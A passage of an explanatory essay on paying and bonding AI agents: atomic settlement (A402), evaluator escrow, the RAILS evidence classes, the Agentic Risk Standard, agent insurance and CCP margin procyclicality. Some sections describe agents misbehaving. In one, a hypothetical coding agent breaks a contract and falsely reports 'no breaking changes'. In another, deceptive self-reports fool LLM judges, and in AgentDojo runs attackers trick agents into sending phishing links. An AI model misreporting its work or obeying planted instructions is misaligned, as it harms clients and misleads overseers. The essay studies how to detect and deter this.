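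1. The vault sets aside $30 of B's deposit and sends B's request to C. If C doesn't answer in time, the money becomes available again.
2. C's hardware runs the program and generates a random secret. It encrypts the data with the secret and produces an incomplete signature on the payment, which only the secret can complete. C sends the encrypted data and the incomplete signature to the vault.
3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional promise to pay.
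4. C sends the secret to the vault, which decrypts the data for B and credits C with $30.

If the vault stops responding at step 4, C can use the secret to complete its signature and claim the money on the blockchain. But doing so publishes the completed signature, from which the vault can calculate the secret. In the scheme A402 uses, the completed signature is the incomplete one plus the secret:

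s = ŝ + t

where ŝ is the incomplete signature, t is the secret and s is the completed signature. If ŝ were 41 and t were 17, C would publish 58, and the vault, which already has 41, would subtract it to get 17. (The real numbers have up to 78 digits, and the addition wraps around at a fixed limit.) So C can't take the money without giving away the key to the data.

The signature guarantees only that B gets the secret, and C might have used that secret to encrypt a blank page. The hardware prevents this because it signs only after running the registered program and encrypting that program's output. Zhang and colleagues call this enforcement-based coupling of payment and service. They contrast it with systems in which a payment merely triggers the work or somebody compares the payment with the outcome afterwards.

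A402 doesn't fully protect sellers from working unpaid. Its definition of a fair exchange allows the exchange to end with the buyer keeping its money and the seller keeping its result. If the vault goes offline before step 3, C has done the work and has no promise of payment. C can sell the same data to someone else, but D can't resell an hour of computing already spent on B's problem. As with delivery versus payment, if the deal falls through, each side keeps what it brought but isn't guaranteed compensation.

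In tests, a prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second. As the number of requests rose from 100 to 10,000, the average time to complete one rose from about 341 to 370 milliseconds. These times include a fixed 200 milliseconds to simulate the seller's work and 10 milliseconds for each network link. Everything outside the blockchain ran on a single server with 192 processor cores. The tests show that the protocol itself adds little delay, but they did not measure how it would perform with real agents on separate machines.

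Li and colleagues calculate that 100 purchases would cost $95.02 in Ethereum fees with x402 and $3.35 with a single A402 channel. Few x402 users would save that much, because the calculation assumes a fee of about 94 cents per payment, several times the mean x402 payment, and x402 traffic has grown on blockchains with much lower fees. The comparison was also published in March 2026, two months before x402 added its own batch settlement.

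The bigger concern is whether the hardware can be trusted. A402 assumes that it keeps its secrets and runs the registered program faithfully, and that the manufacturer's certificates are genuine. Li and colleagues exclude side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Researchers have used such clues more than once to extract keys from trusted hardware. The danger is greater in A402 because the seller runs the machine that is meant to prevent the seller from cheating. If C could extract its hardware's signing key, it could sign for a result that the program never produced and collect the $30.

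A402 is therefore consistent with the impossibility result. It still relies on a third party that everyone trusts in advance, but much of that role has moved from an escrow agent to the processor's manufacturer. That seems reasonable for a 30-cent data call, but it may not be for a job worth enough to justify an attack on the hardware.

### Three meanings of "delivered"

Suppose B sells its study to A through A402 and everything works as designed. A has the file and B has $100. The hardware certifies that B's registered program produced the file, but half of the study's sources may still not support its claims.

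People can mean at least three things when they say that an agent has delivered its work:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A file arrived | A receipt, or the secret that decrypts the file | The file may be blank |
| The agreed program ran | A certificate from trusted hardware | The program may have invented its sources |
| The work is good | An evaluator's judgement | The evaluator may be mistaken |

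Atomic settlement, in which payment and delivery either both happen or both fail, can secure at most the first two claims. Li and colleagues say that A402 releases payment only if the seller has "correctly executed" the request, which in their system means that the registered program ran without interference. A language model can meet that condition and still give a false answer, and C's program can read its database perfectly and return a price that somebody typed in wrongly.

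Even the second claim can be narrower than it sounds. If B's program sends A's question to a model on another company's servers, B's hardware can certify that the program sent the question and received an answer, but not how the other company produced that answer.

For some products, the first two claims are enough. A buyer who knows the fingerprint of a published dataset in advance can check that the right file has arrived. If D promises to run A's program on A's data, D only has to run it correctly. The buyer can easily test some other results, such as code that must pass tests the buyer already has. For jobs like the market study, somebody has to judge the work before the seller gets paid.

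### Escrow with an evaluator

In an escrow with an evaluator, A deposits the $100 before B starts. B can see that the money is there, and A knows that B can't yet take it. On Friday B submits the study and the evaluator reads it. If the evaluator approves, the escrow pays B. If not, it returns the money to A, and B may also forfeit a bond.

The Agent Commerce Protocol, used in the Virtuals network of AI agents, works broadly like this. According to de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, it has an explicit evaluation phase, and the escrow pays out only after an evaluator agent, which earns a fee, has assessed the work. (OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol has the same initials, but it deals with checkout.)

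An evaluator's fee threatens its neutrality mainly when the fee depends on the verdict. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who are promoting a rival system, argue that an evaluator who earns fees in the market isn't neutral. That objection is too broad, since surveyors and arbitrators also charge for their work. But if B's evaluator earns money only when it approves a study, or relies on B for repeat business, it has a reason to overlook bad sources. If A alone chooses the evaluator, it may favor A instead. A hub could appoint evaluators itself and pay them the same amount whatever they decide.

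Evaluation also has to be worth its cost. Suppose that one study in twenty is bad and that the evaluator catches 80% of the bad ones. It then recovers the $100 in 4% of cases, which saves A an average of $4 per study. If a bad study would also cost the manufacturer $5,000, the average saving rises to $204, and a careful review by a human expert may be worthwhile. For a ten-cent lookup with the same error rates and no further damage, the saving is less than half a cent. (These figures leave out good work that the evaluator wrongly rejects, which is a cost to the seller.)

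Escrow also ties up A's money from the start of the job until the evaluator decides. An agent that commissions fifty studies at once must put $5,000 in escrow, even if it expects its own clients to pay it before Friday.

### Grading the evidence before releasing money

RAILS, a June 2026 proposal from de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's company, Evolutionairy AI, would replace the single evaluator with a panel of verifiers and set rules for the evidence they may use. The proposal describes RAILS as a clearinghouse but uses "clearing" to mean deciding whether an agent met its obligation. RAILS doesn't net debts or absorb losses, and it leaves other institutions to hold collateral and default funds.

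RAILS sorts evidence into six classes. The weakest is an unverified report by the agent that did the work, followed by the same report with the agent's signature. A signed statement from a witness and a receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result both rank above these, but RAILS doesn't rank one above the other. Certified output from trusted hardware ranks higher, and a mathematical proof ranks highest. Buyer and seller agree on a minimum class before the work starts. A verifier's vote counts only if every piece of evidence it relied on meets that minimum.

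De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan illustrate this with an imaginary coding agent that earns $1,500 for fixing a payments bug and posts $500 in collateral. The agent fixes the bug by adding a software package from an outside supplier, which the contract forbids without approval. It then reports, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." A language model acting as judge passes the work based on this report, but its vote doesn't count because the contract requires at least certified output and the report is only the agent's own word. A human reviewer also passes the work, but an automatic check of the added packages finds the violation. RAILS releases $1,300, withholds $200 for the cost of removing the package, and holds the collateral during a 24-hour appeal period.

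The floor seems to have made little difference here, since the automatic check would have found the forbidden package whether or not the judge's vote counted. The example is better evidence for writing requirements that a program can test than for the floor, as is another of their examples, in which a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger and the agent buys a 65-watt one for $45. The product's specification shows the mistake at once.

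A market study is harder to verify, because the classes rank evidence by how hard it is to forge rather than by how well it shows the quality of the work. A certified log showing that B's program ran for six hours would outrank a signed opinion from an industry expert who had read the study. If the floor were certified output, a verifier that relied on the expert's opinion could not vote. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that good evidence of where a record came from doesn't show that an agent did its job, and that a verifier can be honest and still wrong.

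They are the only people known to have tested RAILS, and they used invented cases. They gave nine language models 180 reports of completed work and asked whether each job should be paid for. When the only evidence for defective work was the agent's own report, individual models approved between zero and 96.7% of it. The four models that approved none of it approved only about 42% to 50% of the legitimate work. With RAILS, none of the nine models approved any defective work.

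That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the floor rejects every job backed only by a self-report, whether the work is good or bad. In a separate simulation of jobs worth between $1 and $100,000, a fixed floor of certified output let nothing through, while lowering the floor for smaller jobs let 40.7% through. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also ran about 1.23 million simulated events under attack without a breach of the floor, but they describe this as confirming that the software follows its own rules. They have not yet tested it on real payments.

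Some of the cases came in pairs with identically worded reports, one about sound work and the other about defective work. No model approved the honest report more often than the deceptive one. When the models saw a certified log that listed the failed tests, all nine caught every defect. An evaluator of B's study would similarly do better with access to the sources than with only B's assurance that it had checked them.

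RAILS can also end without a verdict. In some of the test cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect, and the protocol marked the job unverifiable and did not settle it. A hub that used RAILS would need a rule for who gets the $100 in such cases. If the money went back to A, B could lose its pay for good work because it lacked the right certificates. If the money went to B, sellers would gain by leaving as little evidence as possible.

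RAILS is also not obviously more neutral than the evaluators it criticises. Evolutionairy AI plans to supply a reliability score to act as the default verifier for every job, so the company would provide both the panel's rules and one of its members.

### Paying suppliers before the client accepts

B's study also depends on C's data and D's computing. Suppose B buys the data for $30 and the computing for $20 on Tuesday, in atomic exchanges. On Friday the evaluator rejects the study because C's data were wrong, and the escrow returns A's $100. Each exchange worked as intended, but B has paid $50 and earned nothing.

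B could avoid this by putting C's $30 in an escrow that pays out only when A accepts the study. C would then wait until Friday to be paid, and would get nothing if A rejected the study because B wrote it badly. D would have even more reason to refuse, since it can show on Tuesday that it supplied the computing. A separate evaluation of C's data would be fairer to both sides, but it would have to happen before B used the data, and checking $30 of data thoroughly may cost more than $30.

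## Margin, bonds and stakes posted for agents

If the evaluator rejects B's study, the escrow returns A's $100 but doesn't pay for a substitute or other losses from the failure. To cover those, B would have to put up its own money, in the same way that X posted $9,000 in the sugar trade before it failed. An agent's deployer can also post money, but a CCP's method for setting the amount doesn't work for a market study.

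### How a CCP sizes margin

The size of initial margin depends on how much the price moves, how long it takes to sell a failed member's position and how sure the CCP wants to be. If daily price changes are independent and normally distributed, the margin is

z × σ × √d × quantity

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily price change, d is the number of days, and z depends on the level of confidence (2.33 for 99%). Suppose that σ is $9 a tonne for sugar. With two days to sell X's 300 tonnes, the CCP needs about $8,900, close to what X posted. With five days and 99.5% confidence, it needs about $15,600.

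Real prices make large jumps more often than this formula predicts, so CCPs also study past prices. The UK version of the EU rules, *Margins*, requires them to use at least the latest 12 months of data, including periods of stress. It also requires them to allow for the time they take to declare a default, not just the time they need to sell. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) require CCPs to test their margin against actual outcomes every day. Margin requirements can rise when markets become volatile, which causes further problems.

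Two days of cover are enough only because X also pays variation margin. X's purchase lasts three months, or about 63 trading days. If X paid nothing until the end, the formula would give a margin of almost $50,000 at 99% confidence. Daily payments prevent losses from building up, so the CCP only has to cover the days after X stops paying. Those payments depend on a current price, so the Reserve Bank of Australia tells CCPs to find a reliable source of timely prices, and generally to set margin higher where prices are less reliable.

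### Collateral for work without a price

B's half-written study has no current price, so B's collateral would have to cover the whole job from the start.

The 99% rule doesn't work well either, because a job often either succeeds or fails completely. Suppose a failed study costs A $5,000. If 5% of studies fail, the loss at the 99th percentile is $5,000, and B has to post all of it. If 0.5% fail, the loss at the 99th percentile is zero, and B posts nothing. A hub could apply the rule to the combined losses on hundreds of jobs, but only if it knew how often those jobs would fail together.

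Collateral for agents works mainly as a bond, also called a stake, which the deployer forfeits if someone proves that a specified failure occurred. Blockchain developers call this forfeiture "slashing". The bond's size depends on how much is needed to discourage the failure, so the hub doesn't need a daily price for the work.

Margin can also discourage bad behaviour. *The Limits of Central Counterparty Clearing* (Koeppl, 2013) distinguishes collateral that insures the other side from collateral that gives a trader a reason to avoid risk. In its model, a buyer can gain privately from an activity that raises the buyer's chance of default. Suppose the activity is worth $50 to the buyer and raises that chance by ten percentage points. Leaving aside other causes of default, the buyer will refrain if defaulting would lose it at least $500. That sum includes its expected profit on the contract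 as well as its collateral, so a more profitable contract needs less collateral.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose B could sell the manufacturer's product plans to a competitor for $400. If G is the gain from cheating and q is the probability that someone detects and proves it, a bond deters a deployer that cares only about its average profit when

q × bond ≥ G.

With q = 0.5 and G = $400, the bond must be at least $800. If the bond were $600, B would lose only $300 on average by cheating and come out $100 ahead. The required bond falls as detection improves, from $4,000 at q = 0.1 to $500 at q = 0.8.

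The condition assumes that B keeps the $400 even when caught. If the hub can also recover the $400, B gains it only half the time, and a bond of $400 is enough. Escrow has the same effect when cheating means submitting worthless work for payment, because an evaluator who spots the problem can withhold the money.

The deployer must also post a separate bond for each job. Suppose B uses the same $800 bond for two clients and can gain $400 by cheating each of them. If it cheats both, the chance that at least one catches it is 75%, assuming the clients detect cheating independently. B gains $800 and loses an average of $600 from the bond, so cheating is profitable again. *SoK: Preconfirmations* (2025), a survey of promises about which transactions a blockchain will include, describes the same weakness when several protocols rely on one deposit.

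### Mistakes nobody intended

A bond can't deter B from inventing a source by accident, because B never weighs the gain against the penalty. Xu observes that nobody can shame an agent into complying or meaningfully fine it. The money belongs to the deployer, who decides which model to use, how much to test it and which jobs to accept.

Suppose that 5% of B's studies are bad and that a program costing $10 a study would reduce this to 1% by checking the sources. The evaluator catches half of the bad studies. With escrow alone, the program saves B's deployer an average of $2 a study in lost fees, so it isn't worth buying. An $800 bond adds $16 to the saving, for a total of $18, which makes the program worth buying.

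The 1% of studies that are still bad would cost the deployer an average of $4 in forfeited bonds for every study it sells, good or bad. The deployer will probably add this to B's price. A bond that pays the victim can therefore compensate for accidents as well as encourage care, but the right size for one purpose may be wrong for the other. If a bad study costs the manufacturer $5,000, an $800 bond covers less than a sixth of the loss.

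### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a proposal Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, combines escrow, collateral and insurance. Both sides start each job by signing an agreement that states the task, the fee, the deadline and how to judge the result. ARS then handles the fee separately from any other money the client entrusts to the agent.

The fee track is an escrow with an evaluator, like the one that held A's $100. ARS provides only this escrow for a job like B's study.

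The principal track is for jobs such as trading, in which the agent must use the client's money, called the principal, before anyone can check the result. It works as follows:

1. The agent asks an underwriter, a party that takes on risk for a fee, to cover the job.
2. The underwriter either refuses or sets a premium for the client and, if it wants one, a collateral requirement for the agent.
3. The client pays the premium and the agent locks up the collateral.
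4. The client's side approves the release of the principal.
5. The agent does the job and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
6. If the job succeeds, the agent gets its collateral back. If it fails in a way the policy covers, the agent can forfeit the collateral, and the underwriter pays the client's loss up to the policy limit.

Hua and colleagues describe a client who wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The agent charges $2 and posts $1 as collateral, and the client pays a premium of 20 cents. If the client declines the cover or the agent refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a human accepts the full risk in writing.

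When an AI assistant acts for the client, releasing the principal requires the assistant's signature and either the human's or the underwriter's. The underwriter can therefore approve the release without waiting for a person. This makes sense when the underwriter would bear the whole loss, but the client would bear any loss above the policy limit.

ARS doesn't prescribe how to price the risk. To simulate it, Hua and colleagues used the formulas

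collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

premium = p × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

where M is the principal and p is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure. The midpoint m is the value of p at which the collateral equals half the principal, and the steepness s controls how sharply the collateral rises around it. The loading λ is an extra charge for capital, running costs and profit. At λ = 0 the premium is actuarially fair, meaning that it equals the loss the underwriter expects to pay.

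With a principal of $1,000, a 15% estimated chance of failure, a midpoint of 0.2 and a steepness of 10, the collateral is $1,000/(1 + e^0.5), or about $378. The underwriter has the other $622 at risk, and the fair premium is 15% of that, or about $93. Over 100 such jobs, it would collect about $9,337 in premiums and expect to pay out the same amount on 15 failures. A loading of 0.2 would raise the premium to $112.

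| Estimated chance of failure | Agent's collateral | Client's fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $41 |
| 15% | $378 | $93 |
| 30% | $731 | $81 |
| 50% | $953 | $24 |

The client of a very risky agent pays a low premium because the agent must post nearly the whole principal. But the collateral never quite reaches the principal, so it can't deter theft by itself. In the worked example, an agent that stole the $1,000 would lose $378 and keep $622, even if theft were always detected. The underwriter would reimburse the client and bear that loss. Making theft unprofitable would also require the agent to lose future business or its deployer to face a claim.

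### A simulation of 5,000 jobs

In the simulation, half the jobs have a principal below about $55, and the average chance of failure is 15%. Each client estimates the risk from a noisy sample of the agent's past jobs and wants cover if the expected loss exceeds the premium. Agents agree to post collateral 90% of the time when the requirement is negligible, a rate that falls steadily to 10% when the requirement equals the principal. When an agent refuses, the client goes ahead uninsured half the time and otherwise cancels. For the $1,000 job above, the agent would agree about 60% of the time, and the client would go ahead uninsured about 20% of the time and cancel about 20% of the time.

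Hua and colleagues first assumed that the underwriter knew each job's true risk. Raising the loading from 0 to 1, which doubles the premium, cut the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% to 12.6%. Clients' average losses fell by 61% at a loading of 0 but by only 24% at a loading of 1, because fewer clients bought cover.

At zero loading the underwriter finished insolvent, with a balance of −1,412. With a loading of 0.1 it finished at 3,419, and its best result was 9,431 at 0.6. Hua and colleagues conclude that a fair premium can't cover unusually large losses. Their formula supports a simpler explanation: an underwriter charging a fair premium expects to break even and has roughly even odds of losing money in any one run. Under either explanation, the underwriter needs a loading or a reserve.

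Underestimating risk did far more damage. When the underwriter mistook every failure for a success and never made the opposite mistake, it estimated every risk as zero and provided cover for free. Adoption rose to 82%, and the underwriter finished at −67,483. Clients did very well, but a real underwriter would have run out of money long before paying all their claims.

These results show how the formulas interact rather than how much ARS would help in practice. Hua and colleagues say they didn't try to calibrate the simulation to real-world rates. Some of them work for t54.ai, which publishes the ARS code, and Virtuals, which runs a market for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

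The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much ARS reduces failures. In the test of estimation errors, it describes the reduction as highest, at about 19%, when the underwriter estimates risk accurately, but then reports 40% to 42% for an underwriter that overestimates it. In any case, posting collateral doesn't make the simulated agents more careful. Each job's chance of failure stays the same, so failures become rarer only because some jobs don't go ahead.

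### Stakes in agent registries

Public registries can record which agents have posted bonds. The best known standard is ERC-8004, whose registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes three registries: one gives each agent an identity, another collects clients' feedback, and a third records independent checks of the agent's work. None of these records is a deposit, so a marketplace that wants bonds has to add them. Zhang and colleagues list stake among the signals that identity-based directories may use to help agents choose whom to deal with.

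Several designs include stakes. The contract code in *AgentCity* (2026) locks a separate stake for each agent and task, which prevents an agent from pledging the same money twice. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) has one AI agent assess the others and trigger slashing automatically. An agent that loses its entire stake might have to post a new one, and perhaps pass new checks, before returning. Automatic slashing is fast, but a mistake by the assessing agent could cost an honest deployer its money before anyone reviews the case.

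*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could post computing time instead of money but leaves the detailed design to future work. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), proposals for stakes and liability rules explain how to settle a claim but leave others to estimate the loss. A hub needs that estimate to decide how large a stake to require.

### Deposits that pay the user

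*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more developed proposal. (Its lead author is Cheng Hua, not the Wenyue Hua who led the work on ARS.) An agent's provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as that its email assistant will write only to people on a list, and deposits money on a blockchain. In one example, the provider deposits 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and promises to pay 0.1 ether for each violation.

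Software records each action the agent takes and then sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so the provider can't secretly change the record later. A user who suspects a violation posts a small bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to supply the full record to an independent verifier. If the provider doesn't supply the record, or the record shows a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back. If the claim fails, the provider keeps the bond.

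The payout doesn't depend on whether the agent broke its promise deliberately. It is a fixed sum that may be more or less than the user's loss, and the provider pays it from its own deposit. Because no outside party takes on the risk, the system isn't insurance in the usual sense, despite its name.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested their system for detecting violations on recorded runs of AI agents. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. After they changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and other details more clearly, that figure rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

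The overall detection rates depend heavily on one benchmark, AgentDojo, in which attackers try to trick agents into taking specific actions. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks there, but the researchers had written some promises with those attacks in mind. One of these promises banned the exact phishing link the attacker wanted the agent to send. In a harder test with customer-service agents, the system initially detected violations in only 49 of 274 runs (18%). Better records raised this to 164 (60%).

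If these rates applied to the $400 example, better records would reduce the bond needed to deter cheating from about $2,240 to $670. This is only an illustration, because a deliberate cheat might hide its actions better than these agents did, and a user has to become suspicious before anyone checks the record.

All of a provider's users also share one deposit. With 1 ether on deposit and payouts of 0.1 ether, the first ten successful claims would empty it, and later claimants would have to wait for the provider to add money. If a defect made a hundred sessions fail on the same day, most of the users might get nothing.

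A dishonest provider can pose as a user, trigger violations in its own sessions and collect the payouts before real victims do. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge this attack and point out that users can check the balance before they start a session, but the balance may be gone by the end. A hub could make the attack expensive by destroying part of every forfeited deposit, but this would leave less for real victims.

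### Harm beyond the deployer's means

Suppose B's deployer has $2,000 in total, and there is a 1% chance that B will cause a client to lose $50,000. A $100 safeguard would eliminate the risk. It would prevent an average loss of $500, so it is worth buying. But the deployer can't lose more than $2,000, so the safeguard would save the deployer only $20 on average, and the deployer has little reason to pay $100 for it. Lawyers call a party that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof.

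A $10,000 bond would be just large enough to make the safeguard worth buying, but this deployer can't post one. A hub that required it would exclude B from the job, which may be the right outcome if nobody else will cover the loss. A $2,000 bond would at least stop the deployer from spending or moving that $2,000 before the client could claim it.

A richer deployer can create the same problem deliberately by running each agent through a separate company with few assets. A hub would then need a guarantee from the parent company as well as a bond from the subsidiary that runs the agent.

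The developer of the underlying model may not cover the difference either. According to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A deployer that pays $50 a month for a model could generally recover no more than $600 from the developer, even if a fault in the model caused the whole $50,000 loss.

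### Starting again under a new name

A deployer that loses a bond may register a new agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies when such a deployer would give up a good reputation for one large gain. It distinguishes an agent's protocol identity, its entry in a registry, from its economic identity, which ties it to a person or company that can suffer consequences. ERC-8004 provides only a protocol identity.

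A good reputation has two opposite effects in their model. It brings future business, which the agent would lose by cheating, but it also persuades clients to trust the agent with more money, so there is more to steal. Suppose that an agent handles $1,000 and could take $800 of it. If it stays honest, it earns a $100 fee but forgoes 5% of its stake, which it could have earned by investing that money elsewhere. Ignoring future business and the cost of doing good work, cheating pays if

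$800 − stake − cost of starting again > $100 − 5% of stake.

If a new identity costs nothing, the stake must be about $737 to make cheating unprofitable. If the agent would have to spend $200 to re-establish itself, a stake of $526 is enough. The model assumes that a cheating agent always loses its stake, so a hub that missed some cheating would need to require a larger stake.

A bond is useful because the deployer has to post it again for every new identity. Xu argues that agents without assets would be "creditless" under traditional lending, and proposes that they stake their reputation instead. But destroying a reputation compensates nobody, and it does little to deter a deployer that can easily build another.

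Agents can also acquire reputations they haven't earned. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so a cheat could buy an agent with a good record. The feedback registry blocks ratings from addresses it recognises as the owner's or an operator's, but an owner can still rate the agent from another address. *AgentValve* cites measurements showing that removing feedback from suspect reviewers would leave between 15.8% and 86.8% of rated agents with none, depending on the blockchain.

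A hub should be careful about reducing bonds for agents with good records. If an agent can lower its bond from $800 to $200 by completing fifty small jobs honestly, it might do those jobs just to prepare for a large theft. The hub could avoid this by giving discounts only to deployers whose legal identity it has checked.

### Slashing honest agents

Deterrence also becomes more expensive when an evaluator sometimes punishes good work. If f is the probability that an honest agent loses its bond, honesty costs f × bond on average, and the condition becomes

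(q − f) × bond ≥ G.

With q = 0.5, G = $400 and f = 7.4%, the false alarm rate in the test above, the bond must be about $939 instead of $800. If an evaluator checked every study, an honest agent would lose an average of $69 per study, most of its $100 fee. Honest deployers would have to raise their prices or leave the market. If f were as high as q, no bond could deter cheating, because honest and dishonest agents would lose their bonds equally often.

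Some false alarms come from reading a rule too literally. In one run that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The system recorded a violation because the address wasn't on the approved list. The researchers traced 15 of their 22 false alarms to information that appeared only in ordinary text, and the other seven to ambiguous rules.

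Users can also provoke violations on purpose. The same system pays a user who tricks an agent into breaking its promise, on the grounds that a reliable agent should resist manipulation. This gives providers a reason to make their agents more secure, but it also encourages users to attack them. A hub could hold slashed money until the deployer has had a chance to appeal, but victims would then wait longer for compensation.

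### Who can afford a bond

For a company that can borrow at 10% a year, posting an $800 bond for a week on a $100 study costs only about $1.50. But a developer who doesn't have $800 can't take the job at all, and one who wants to run twenty such jobs at once needs $16,000. Requirements like these would favour large deployers even when small ones did better work.

Koeppl identifies another reason why good traders may have to post too much. If a CCP can't observe how risky each trader is, and both sides of a trade gain by hiding the risk, it has to demand from everyone the collateral appropriate to the worst trader, which makes some trades no longer worthwhile. He concludes that central clearing works best when members are similar and the market is liquid. AI agents range from simple price lookups to systems that trade with other people's money, so a single bond would be too high for some and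 too low for others.

A hub could instead set bonds by type of job and spend more on detection, since doubling q halves the bond needed. It could also let someone else post the bond. Builders commonly do this with a performance bond, in which a company called a surety promises to pay if the builder doesn't finish the work. A surety could charge B's deployer a fee and post $800 on its behalf. But the deployer would then have none of its own money at risk, so the bond would deter it only if the surety could later recover the $800 from it.

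## Collateral calls that spread a failure

The $800 bond in the earlier examples stayed the same once B had posted it. A CCP raises and lowers initial margin as its estimate of risk changes, and a hub might want to do the same with bonds, so that deployers post more when their agents become less reliable. But the estimate can rise for many members on the same day, and some of them may not have the money to post more.

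### How a margin call feeds on itself

X needed about $8,900 of initial margin when the standard deviation of the daily sugar price change was $9 a tonne. If that doubles to $18, the margin doubles too, and X has to post another $8,900. Every other member with a position in sugar gets a similar call. Unlike variation margin, initial margin stays at the CCP, so the members as a group have less cash.

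A member without enough cash to meet a margin call has to sell assets. If several members sell their sugar contracts, the price falls further, the measured standard deviation rises again, and the CCP asks for more margin. Regulators call margin procyclical when it rises in bad times and may make them worse.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models this loop. In the model, some customers want to sell shares before the matching buyers arrive, and speculators buy the shares in the meantime, partly with borrowed money. Lenders require margin on each share, set so that losses exceed it only 1% of the time. The speculators' total margin can't exceed their capital.

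In one example, the price of a share was $130, its true value falls to $120, and customers want to sell 30 shares to speculators who have $900. In the simplest version, the margin on each share is

2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × change in price).

At a price of $120, the margin is about $30 per share, so the speculators' $900 just covers all 30 shares. At $110, the margin is about $37, and the same $900 covers only 24 shares, even though they are now underpriced. With slightly more realistic assumptions about what the lenders infer from the price, the market can settle at either $120 or about $94. If the speculators first lose $150 on other business, the market can no longer settle at $120.

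Speculators who already own shares also lose money as the price falls, which forces them to sell more. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this the loss spiral, and the effect of rising margins the margin spiral. For each dollar the speculators lose, the price falls by

1 / (k − a − b)

where a measures how quickly margins rise as the price falls, and b is the number of shares the speculators already hold. The value of k depends on the current margin and on how readily customers hold back their sales when the price drops. Suppose k is 10, a is 2 and b is 3. Without either spiral, the price would fall by 10 cents for each dollar lost. The margin spiral alone raises this to 12.5 cents and the loss spiral alone to 14.3 cents, but together they raise it to 20 cents.

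The loop doesn't always start. If speculators have capital to spare, a small loss has no effect on the price. Whether it starts also depends on what lenders know. If they know that the price has dropped only because the buyers are late, they can reduce the margin, since the price will probably recover. But if they see only the price, they may mistake the shortage of buyers for bad news about the shares and raise the margin.

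### March 2020

When Covid-19 hit financial markets in March 2020, CCPs called for far more margin than usual. The *Review of margining practices* (2022), by the international standard-setters for banks (BCBS), payment systems (CPMI) and securities markets (IOSCO), measured the increase using surveys of CCPs, their members and those members' clients. CCPs' daily calls for variation margin rose from about $25 billion in February to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March. The initial margin they required rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and the middle of March.

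To find out why initial margin had risen, the CCPs calculated how much they would have required if members' positions had not changed. That amount rose by about as much as the actual requirement, so most of the increase came from volatility and how the CCPs' models responded to it, not from new trades. Required margin rose by 62% at CCPs for exchange-traded derivatives, but by only about 20% at those clearing interest rate swaps and currency products traded outside exchanges.

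The second half of the loop, where calls force sales and sales cause more calls, is harder to find in the data. Clients paid mainly from cash, although they sold more assets than in February. Members reported that clients met at least 93% of calls on the day they were due. According to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks supported the funding markets. Firms trying to raise cash at the same time do seem to have spread the stress, but margin calls weren't the main cause of the wider rush for cash. Nobody knows how far the loop would have gone without central bank support, and a hub for agents couldn't expect such support.

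For derivatives that don't go through a CCP, most large banks calculate initial margin with a standard model from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. The model reacts slowly to volatility by design, and margin under it hardly changed in March. But the share of tests in which one day's price move exceeded the margin rose from less than 1% in February to more than 5%. The banks therefore avoided a large margin call, but more of their possible losses were uncovered.

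### Paying more in calm times

CCPs commonly use three tools to make calls smaller. They collect a buffer of extra margin in calm times and let members use it when requirements rise. They set a floor that stops margin from falling below a level based on a long price history. They also permanently include a past crisis in the margin calculation.

The table applies invented versions of these tools to X's 300 tonnes. The buffer is 25% of the ordinary margin, and the floor keeps the standard deviation used at $12 or more. In the last row, a past crisis in which the standard deviation was $24 has a weight of one quarter.

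| Tool | Margin at $9 | Margin at $18 | Call when risk doubles | Extra cost in calm times, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8,900 | $17,800 | $8,900 | – |
| Buffer | $11,100 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $220 |
| Floor | $11,900 | $17,800 | $5,900 | $300 |
| Past crisis in the model | $12,600 | $19,300 | $6,700 | $370 |

Each tool makes X pay part of the call in advance. The buffer is the cheapest here, but once X has used it, nothing is left for a second shock until the CCP collects it again. The floor makes no difference once the standard deviation is above $12. Including a past crisis costs the most but leaves the CCP with more cover when risk doubles, though the CCP has to guess which past crisis the next one will resemble.

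In the 2022 survey, about half of the CCPs had no formal framework for limiting procyclicality, although many of those still used tools to limit it. Some CCPs set limits, ranging from 25% to 80%, on how much margin should rise in five days. Commodity markets became very volatile after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Asian Banker's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO analyse margining dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets* reports that many CCPs have kept or introduced measures to limit the speed and size of margin increases.

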